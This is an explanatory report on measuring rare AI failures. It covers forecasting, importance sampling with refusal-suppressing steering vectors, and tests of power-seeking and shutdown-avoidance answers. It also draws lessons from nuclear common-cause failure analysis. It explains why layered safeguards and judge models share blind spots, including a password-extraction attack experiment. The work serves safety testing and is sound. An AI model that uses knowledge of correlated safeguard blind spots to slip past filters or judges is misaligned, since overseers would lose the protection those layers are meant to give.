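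Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty became about three times larger. Without the reasoning, a grader can hardly tell that a model was more uncertain than its answer suggested.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both sets of results, their ranking almost matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may also mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up. If so, the agreement is little evidence that ordinary conversations reveal a model's rare and serious failures when the stakes are high.

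### The floor

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At five billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen almost 25,000 times a day.

The lowest detectable rate is higher for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. In their registered plan, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 replies and a margin for bad luck, they could only expect to detect new behaviours that occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies. The audit found none in GPT-5.4's real traffic, which is reassuring about common failures if the audit is as sensitive as they assumed. The evidence for its sensitivity is one fairly common behaviour, which it found in hindsight.

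With ten times the computing power, a developer can detect failures that are only about ten times rarer. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. To say anything about such failures, a developer has to learn more from each test than whether the model failed.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues use each query's elicitation probability, which shows how likely the query is to produce a failure even when the model answers it safely. A developer who measures these probabilities can also see how much the highest one rises as the number of queries grows.

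They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises from minus infinity to infinity as p goes from 0 to 1. They then take the ten queries with the highest scores. For each score, they plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is that share. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S equal to 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability. The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions approach one of three shapes, and for one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight.

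For example, suppose that a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, and the tenth worst has one of one in 100,000. The tenth worst marks the top 1% of queries, so it is roughly what one would expect as the worst of 100. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 raises the score by 0.51, and on a straight line every further tenfold increase adds the same amount:

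| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.44 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.42 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.91 | 8.3% |

The last two rows are forecasts. If the developer had simply asked each of the 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures, and would have had no warning that a query with an 8% chance of failure was likely to turn up among 100,000. (The example draws its line through two points, where the real method uses ten.)

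Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little compute because it doesn't require generating any text. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

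Across a wider range of models and test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must often have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

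In a second set of experiments, on ordinary use, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

The largest deployment in these experiments was less than 1,000 times the size of the test. One day of ChatGPT's traffic is about 50,000 times the size of a 100,000-query test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking this would take billions of queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't cover users who change their requests in response to the model or find new uses for it.

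### Why the forecast errs

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out mathematically how this forecast goes wrong. Part of the error comes from fitting a line to a few extreme points and extending it far beyond them. On average, this makes the forecast too high for almost any test size and deployment size a developer would choose. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, and this bias is consistent with the finding that the line underestimated the risk only about a third of the time.

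Another part of the error comes from the shape of the tail. If the true curve bends down more steeply than a straight line, the forecast overestimates by even more. If it flattens out, the two errors partly cancel. Schwarzer and Niekum applied several measures to WildChat conversations, including toxicity and reply length, and found tails of very different shapes. A correction that works for one kind of failure may therefore be wrong for another.

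The dangerous case is a rare type of input on which the model fails much more often than on the rest. Suppose that one query in 10,000 is in a language that the model's safety training barely covered. A test of 900 queries has a 91% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 90,000 will include about nine. The ten worst queries in the test then give almost no information about the worst queries in use, and the forecast is too low even if the line fits the test data well.

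Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case by telling a small model to keep a password secret and mixing a few highly effective attacks into a large set of weaker ones. In one illustration, the worst prompt's forecast chance of extracting the password was about 35%, but the real figure was about 93%.

They propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error, measured on the logarithm of the probability, by a factor of about 60. In early attempts, the model often became more predictable by failing more frequently. They prevented this by blocking any training signal that would have raised the risk on an input. The main experiments used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and a simple grid game, so it's too early to say whether the method would work on a large model.

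### Estimating the risk of a single input

The forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring small ones takes many samples. If a query has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, 500 samples will contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events.

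They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They sample k answers from this version, and a judge model decides which ones are harmful. Each harmful answer then receives a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by k:

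(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where p and q are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original and unsafe versions, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of these answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. Out of 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000. In practice, the weights vary widely, and a few large ones can make up most of the sum. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the unsafe version close to the original, for example by switching to the original model after the first few words.

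They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open models. It matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless but leading questions. The estimates make it possible to apply forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues to harmful answers in general, instead of to one fixed wording. The researchers also showed that rewording a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so the estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another.

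The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers usually lack, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimate. Schwarzer and Niekum raise a more basic objection to importance sampling. The unsafe version has to produce every kind of failure the original could produce, but building such a version generally requires already knowing what the tester is trying to find out. If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the samples.

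In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed a different use for an unsafe version. They blend its predictions for each next word with the original model's and vary the proportions. When the unsafe version makes up most of the blend, harmful answers are common and easy to count. As the original model's share grows, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers falls roughly along a straight line. They extend that line to a share of 100% to estimate the original model's rate.

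They tested this on requests that Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, had refused 100 times out of 100, to tell which it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer attempts and did better than importance sampling. However, the comparison measures how well the method ranks the requests, and it could rank them well even if all its probabilities were ten times too low. The straight line is also only an observation about one pair of models.

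*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes another method, which steers sampling towards unusual outputs step by step and doesn't need a second model. The experiments measured the readability of a small model's stories, so the method's value for safety testing has not yet been shown.

### Scoring the estimates

It isn't obvious how to compare these methods. If the true probability is one in a million, estimates of one in 10 million and one in 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while the overestimate might only lead to unnecessary work. Earlier research used a measure called the Itakura–Saito loss, which gives the underestimate a penalty of 6.7 and the overestimate 1.4. It gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty, which is awkward because some methods return zero whenever they fail to find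 an example.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced a measure of estimation error that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They used it to compare several methods on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, five steps with a one-in-ten chance each make up an event with a chance of one in 100,000. This method generally did best when both kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method did best because it tended to overestimate.

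The best estimator therefore depends on what the estimate is for. A developer checking for catastrophic failures may prefer one that tends to overestimate, while a developer deciding which minor faults to fix first would want the more accurate one. Parulekar and Liu could make this comparison only because earlier researchers had found the true probabilities by running each model on more than four billion random inputs. The models had one to four layers, and the event was always the output of a particular next word. Nobody knows the true probability of harmful behaviour that rare in a large model, so estimates of it can't be checked in the same way.

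## How nuclear risk assessment treats independent and common-cause failures

### Calculating accidents too rare to count

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the rates of very rare failures long before AI developers did. Reactor cores melt too rarely for a plant's owner to measure the rate directly, but failures of pumps, valves and generators are common enough to measure. The industry uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to compute accident frequencies from chains of these component failures.

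The analyst first lists the initiating events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of grid power, and estimates how often each occurs. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst then assumes that an event has happened and identifies each combination of failures that would then damage the core. An event tree sets out these combinations. It forks at each system the plant needs in order to respond, with one branch for success and one for failure, so each path through the tree is a possible accident sequence.

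A fault tree gives the probability that one of these systems fails. The analyst starts from the system's failure and works back to the component failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins two failures when either would disable the system, and the analyst roughly adds their probabilities. If both must happen, the analyst uses an AND gate and multiplies the probabilities. The component probabilities come largely from operating records. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* supplies them for the NRC's models of US plants.

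Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 50 years, all its emergency generators fail in one of every 10,000 such outages, and its staff then fail to restore power in time one time in ten. This sequence occurs with a frequency of 1/50 × 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in 5 million per year. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency, which they state per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives the NRC's goals as below one in 10,000 for core damage and below one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. The second goal is stricter because a damaged core does much less harm if the containment building holds.

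### When redundant parts fail together

The figure of one in 10,000 for the generators came from an AND gate, which multiplied the two generators' chances of failing to start, each 1 in 100 per demand. This is correct only if the failures are independent. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the general rule that the chance of both failing is the chance that one fails multiplied by the chance that the other fails given that the first has. If both generators run on fuel from the same contaminated delivery, the chance that the other fails given that the first has could be close to 1.

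The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that happen independently and those from a cause that also disables its twins. The beta factor, β, is the share that comes from the shared cause. If Q is the total probability that one generator fails, the chance that both fail is approximately

((1 − β)Q)² + βQ.

With Q at 1% and β at 5%, the first term is 0.9 in 10,000 and the second is 5 in 10,000. The total is 5.9 in 10,000, almost six times the result under independence. For three or four generators, only the exponent in the first term changes:

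| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 5.0 in 10,000 |

An engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of six with two generators and 500 with three. The mistake also makes a third generator look like a better purchase than it is. Under independence, it would cut the risk by 99%, but with the shared cause, it cuts the risk by only 15%. Keeping two generators and halving β would cut the risk by 42%. The owner might halve β by buying the generators from different manufacturers or having different crews maintain them.

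Testing one generator at a time can't measure how often both fail together, because each one fails once in 100 demands whether β is zero or 100%.

### Measuring shared causes

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. In practice, a maintenance error might stop two generators out of three. The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses, allows for this. For a group of m identical components, the factor α_k is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail:

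α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m),

where n_k is the number of events that disabled exactly k components. If a type of plant with three generators has had 100 failure events, and 97 of them disabled one generator, two disabled a pair and one disabled all three, the alpha factors are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01.

The counts come from a database of common-cause failures that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. Two or more components in the same system must have failed or deteriorated within a limited time, from a single shared cause, for an event to qualify. In Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, the general average for a pair of components is about 2%, so roughly one failure event in 50 disables both. For a group of three, about 0.5% of events disable all of them. The values for particular components vary widely:

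| Component and failure | Share of failure events that disable both of a pair |
|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generator fails to start | 0.8% |
| Emergency diesel generator fails while running | 1.4% |
| Motor-driven emergency feedwater pump fails to start | 3.7% |
| Debris screen at the cooling-water intake clogs | 15% |

The screens are at the top because a storm that fills the water with debris sends it towards every screen at once.

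*Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for turning alpha factors into probabilities. If each of three generators fails once in 100 demands and the plant tests them at staggered times, the general averages imply that all three fail together about 5 times in 100,000 demands. That is a tenth of the figure in the earlier example, which used a beta factor of 5%, but still 50 times the figure for independent failures. Almost all of the probability of losing all three comes from the 0.5% of events that disable the whole group.

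The evidence for that small percentage is thin, even though the industry has kept detailed records for decades. From 2006 to 2020, the database recorded one common-cause failure of emergency diesel generators to start and about 153 independent ones. Ma and Kvarfordt combine such counts with the average for all components to get the estimate of 0.8% for a pair, with a plausible range of about 0.1% to 2.2%.

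Plants also have component groups of different sizes, so the estimates depend partly on analysts' judgement of what an event at one plant would have done at another. The single generator event disabled both generators in a group of two. To estimate the factors for a group of three, analysts count it as half a double failure and half a triple failure, which assumes a 50% chance that a third generator would have failed too. Analysts used to assume an 85% chance that a third component would fail, until a review found this too pessimistic and recommended 50%.

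Common-cause failures are also becoming rarer. The database has 164 events for 1997 to 2001, or about 33 a year, but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, or about three a year. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that the lack of failures will make the factors harder and harder to estimate. An AI developer has the same difficulty when its tests stop finding failures.

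### Asking why a component failed

An average over all causes can be misleading when the cause of a failure is known. A failed component's twin is probably fine if the cause was a worn bearing, but it is in more danger if the cause was a design error or a flood. When Ma and colleagues split the general averages by cause, the alpha factors for environmental causes were two to three times the overall average, and those for faults internal to a component were about half of it. Plant owners had asked for this split because the NRC raises its estimated probability of a common-cause failure after one component fails, and the usual factors include causes unrelated to that failure. One weakness of the split figures is that they pool data from dissimilar components.

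The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) also rejects the argument, made by plant owners, that a failure was independent because the redundant component still works. The underlying problem is often organisational, such as a poor maintenance procedure. If one generator fails because of such a procedure, a single successful start of the second doesn't show that the procedure left it unharmed. A spring or switch that differs between the two is also weak evidence of independence if the same procedure governs both. The NRC accepts that its approach can overestimate the risk in some cases and underestimate it in others.

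When analysts can identify a shared cause in advance, they add it to the fault tree as a separate event. In a study of the Surry plant in Virginia, for example, they found that steam could disable all three pumps of the emergency feedwater system, and added this mechanism to the tree. *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), published by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, recommends such explicit modelling wherever possible. Beta and alpha factors cover the remaining shared causes. The report also cites two comparisons of the available models, which found that the choice of model matters little if analysts use consistent data. It adds that most PRAs completed shortly before its publication had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to core damage frequency.

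### The Reactor Safety Study

The first attempts to calculate reactor risk failed. In 1953, the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons, proposed examining each link in the chain of small malfunctions that could lead to a disaster and combining the probabilities. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that the company concluded eight months later that it could not obtain realistic figures. Its engineers had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians didn't understand the reactors. Regulators relied instead on a list of "credible" accidents that every design had to survive. The nuclear industry adopted fault trees from the Minuteman missile programme in the 1960s.

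The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first full PRA of nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work, and the NRC published the final version in October 1975. It put the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The study recognised common-mode failures, as it called them, but had few data on them. For some redundant components, it took the geometric mean of the failure probabilities under independence and complete dependence. For the two generators above, this would give one in 1,000, which is halfway between one in 10,000 and one in 100 on a logarithmic scale.

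In 1977, after heavy criticism of the study, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group's September 1978 report supported the general method but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it found the stated uncertainties much too small. The NRC then withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with identifying key weaknesses behind that accident, which restored its reputation. The study's ability to find weak points was easier to confirm than its estimate of how often accidents happen, because a single accident provides little evidence about a rate.

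### Three shared causes

In March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables when they set fire to the foam sealant. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables. One reactor lost all its emergency cooling systems because their cables ran through the same area, although the pumps were undamaged. Operators kept the core covered with pumps meant for other purposes. An analyst who looked only at the failure rates of pumps would have missed the risk that one fire could disable every emergency cooling system.

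At the Salem plant in New Jersey, an automatic shutdown signal was supposed to open two circuit breakers, and opening either one would insert the control rods and stop the reactor. Twice in four days in February 1983, neither opened. Both relied on the same kind of trip device, which the plant had not maintained properly. If each breaker had failed independently once in 1,000 demands, the chance of both failing on two particular demands would have been one in a trillion. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, using a command that also triggered a second device without the fault. In 1984, the NRC required plants like Salem to install backup equipment that differs from the main shutdown system.

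In March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the emergency generators started. The tsunami that followed flooded generators and the electrical equipment they depended on, leaving only one of 13 generators usable. Three reactor cores melted. The American alpha factors for starting cover failures to start, and these generators had started. The records behind those factors did not cover the flood, so a PRA would have had to include it as an initiating event with a realistic frequency.

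Fukushima also exposed a weakness in studying one reactor at a time. The US database records common-cause failures within a single reactor unit. Ma and colleagues say that applying its factors to equipment at neighbouring units would probably exaggerate the risk in most cases, because the links between units are likely to be weaker than those within one. Idaho National Laboratory plans to search for shared failures across whole sites.

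### Identical software

Digital safety systems are the closest nuclear equivalent to copies of one AI model. A plant might have four channels that each read the reactor's temperature and pressure and vote on whether to shut it down. The sensors and circuits in the four channels wear out at different times, but if all four channels run the same program, they share any programming error.

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao et al., 2022) describes a software failure as occurring when a trigger, meaning certain operating conditions, activates a hidden defect. Identical channels share the defect, but they all fail together only if the trigger reaches all of them. If two channels are off for maintenance or read different sensors, for instance, the trigger may cause only some channels to fail.

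There are few data on such failures, so Shorthill and colleagues estimate the beta factor by scoring a system on features such as diversity, testing and the similarity of its inputs. The hardware version of this method never gives a beta factor above 0.3, but they raised the limit to 0.999 for software. At that value, if one channel fails once in 100 demands, two identical channels fail together almost as often. The second channel therefore adds almost no protection against software errors, though it still helps if a circuit burns out. The score depends on expert judgement, so the method is better suited to comparing designs than to establishing an absolute failure rate.

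Since 1993, the NRC has told applicants to assume, whatever the beta factor, that a shared software fault disables the digital safety system, and to analyse what would happen in each accident that the plant's safety report covers. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needs another way to perform that function, or a different function that gives adequate protection. This backup must be unlikely to have the same fault, so it can't be a second copy of the program. Plants must also have separate displays and manual controls in the main control room.

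The NRC's guidance has allowed applicants to skip this analysis for a device simple enough to test with every possible combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states. A small logic circuit may qualify, but a language model has too many possible inputs to be tested this way. In 2023, the Commission also allowed applicants to use risk estimates to argue for less protection against a particular software fault, but those estimates depend on the missing data.

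Ma and colleagues distinguish faults that disable redundant copies of the software from faults in a digital system that controls several kinds of equipment. In the second case, one error could stop pumps and close valves that have no parts in common. Beta and alpha factors don't fit this case well because they describe groups of similar components. The dependence should be modeled in the event and fault trees instead.

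### Predictions and the accident record

After Fukushima, critics pointed out that major accidents had happened much more often than PRAs suggested. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, wrote their report for the NRC partly in response. How large the gap is depends on what one counts. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States:

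| What to count | Number | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Melted cores at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents at those three plants | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| US accidents only | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |

A critic of PRA could add earlier accidents that melted only a little fuel to the count, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, and a defender could remove Chernobyl because its reactor design differed greatly from American ones.

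The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the world should have had about one by now, but five cores have melted. If the melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be one in 270, which would be strong evidence against applying the estimate to the whole world. But a single tsunami caused the three melts at Fukushima, so the five melts came from three independent accidents. The chance of three or more such accidents when one is expected is about one in 12, which is much weaker evidence. All five melts count toward the average rate, but they provide only three independent pieces of evidence about it.

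The US record is an even weaker test. If the rate were one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years would be 22%, so a single accident is not very surprising. Under the approximate interval given earlier for one observed failure, the true US rate could be anywhere from one in 50,000 to about one in 1,000.

George Apostolakis, the NRC commissioner who started the project behind the report by Siu and colleagues, was concerned that the critics' statistics oversimplified the matter. His concern was reasonable, because a worldwide average combines different designs, sites and decades, and is a poor guide to the risk at a particular plant in Virginia today. Operators also changed their training and equipment after each accident. But if analysts discard every accident whose cause the industry has since fixed, they will never find evidence against the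 models in the accident record.

Critics also complained that PRAs had not predicted the Fukushima accident, but Apostolakis thought this misunderstood the models' purpose. A PRA estimates the frequencies of types of accident and doesn't predict a particular one. The complaint is still fair if the models omitted an important hazard or greatly underestimated its frequency, because the total accident frequency they give is then too low as well. The NRC doesn't base decisions on PRA results alone, which limits the harm from such errors.

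Near misses add some evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* explains that the NRC uses PRA to judge how close a plant came to core damage when safety equipment failed. If both generators fail while the grid is still supplying power, nobody is hurt, but analysts can learn a good deal about how likely an accident would have been if the grid had failed too.

### All must fail, or any one

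For the most part, common-cause analysis concerns redundant parts that must all fail before anything bad happens. Correlation then makes an accident more likely. In other systems, one failure is enough to do harm, and correlation then makes any harm at all less likely, as in the earlier example of failures in batches. The same two generators show both effects:

| Relationship between failures | Chance that both fail | Chance that at least one fails | Expected failures |
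|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.02 |
| Beta factor of 5% | 0.06% | 1.94% | 0.02 |
| Always fail together | 1% | 1% | 0.02 |

Suppose two generators each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If a plant needs only one of them, complete correlation between their failures makes losing both 100 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. If the generators instead stand in different towns and each injures a bystander when it fails, complete correlation nearly halves the chance that anyone gets hurt that day.

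AI deployments contain both arrangements. Layers of safeguards resemble the generators in one plant, because a harmful action has to get past all of them. Copies of a model that serve different users are more like machines in different towns, because one copy can do harm even if the others cause none, so one can't simply multiply the copies' risk by a beta factor from a nuclear plant.

The nuclear industry has both arrangements too. Generators back each other up within a plant, but one reactor doesn't back up another against a meltdown. If the three Fukushima cores had melted independently in different years, the world would have had five major nuclear accidents instead of three, with the same number of melted cores. But the harm might have been different, because the hydrogen explosion at the first reactor damaged cables that workers had laid to restore power to the second, which made the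 second meltdown harder to prevent.

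## Why layered AI safeguards can miss the same failure

### Multiplying miss rates

Developers often use several layers of safeguards against harmful requests, such as refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. If three layers each miss 1% of harmful requests and fail independently, one harmful request in a million gets past all three (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). A few thousand test requests are enough to estimate each layer's miss rate, so a developer can calculate the one-in-a-million figure without running a test that could check it.

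Now suppose that one harmful request in 1,000 is of a kind that all three layers miss. Each layer's overall miss rate can still be 1%, so, as with the backup generators, testing the layers separately won't reveal the problem. But about one harmful request in 1,000 gets through, a thousand times as many as before. (This corresponds to a beta factor of 10%.) Eliminating every miss outside this shared blind spot would barely change that rate. Adding a fourth layer that catches only half of all harmful requests would halve it, as long as that layer also catches half of those in the blind spot.

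*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies miss rates in this way to calculate residual risk, but warns that the layers may not be independent. An input that fools a model can also fool a judge model from the same provider. If the filter on requests can't parse transliterated Telugu, the filter on answers probably can't either, so miss rates measured in English understate the risk in India.

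Layers can also fail together without a complete blind spot, because some requests are harder for all of them. Suppose that 10% of harmful requests are hard, and that each layer misses 9.1% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the rest. Each layer's average miss rate is again 1%, and the layers still err independently on any given request. But about 75 harmful requests in a million get past all three, because 91% of each layer's misses are on the hard requests.

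Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general rule for two stages of checking, building on work by the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that two layers miss a harmful request x, and they err independently on any given request, then

P(both miss) = E[a] · E[b] + Cov(a, b),

where E is the average over requests and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when requests that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. Simple multiplication is correct only if the covariance is zero, for example because one layer is equally likely to miss every harmful request. The miss rates must also come from the same mix of requests that the layers will meet in use. Littlewood and Miller showed that the covariance can even be negative, if the layers work so differently that what is hard for one is easy for the other. In that case, fewer requests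 get through than multiplication predicts.

A developer could avoid assuming that the layers fail independently by testing them all together. But by the rule of three, supporting a joint failure rate of one in a million would take about three million harmful test requests, with none getting past every layer. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. They also found the other arguments for independence too weak to take it as given.

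### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a vote among the versions decides each output. The combined system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, then ran every program on a million random test cases.

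Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The students were told not to discuss the project, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. They limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that N-version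 programming never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. More than half of the 48 made no mistakes in a million tests. Still, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. One program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of that expected figure. Without it, about 31 shared failures would be expected, but the other programs still had at least 419.

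Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the programming language didn't prevent this. In each of the three languages, there were 419 tests on which at least two programs failed.

### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) looked for shared errors among more than 350 models, mostly using multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the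 same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

These percentages can't be used as joint miss rates for safeguards. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often the models chose the same wrong answer. A filter that either blocks a request or lets it through can miss in only one way, so the relevant rate for two filters is how often both miss the same request. The results apply more directly when one model grades another's answers. A judge model that shares a wrong belief with the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

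In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, discarded the programs that failed basic tests, and checked whether the remaining programs' failures coincided. On average, 66% of pairs of programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. For edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the figure was 72%.

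Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. The two studies measured different things. In the programming study, the weaker models often shared simple faults that the stronger ones avoided, such as using methods too slow for large inputs. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models' errors are becoming more alike.

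In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three companies' models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But part of the correlation would exist without any shared bias, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither favours one answer over the other.

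### How much imperfect layers still help

Layers don't have to be independent to be useful. Hatton argued this for human-written software, and Ron and colleagues tested it by forming all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and letting each group vote. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million tests, while groups averaged 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

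Voting therefore removed two thirds of the failures. Much of this gain came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, the single programs would have averaged only 173 failures. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million tests.

In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, voting raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. These gains were 43% to 44% of what would have been expected if the programs' errors had been independent. No combination did better than the best single model, which was right 98% of the time.

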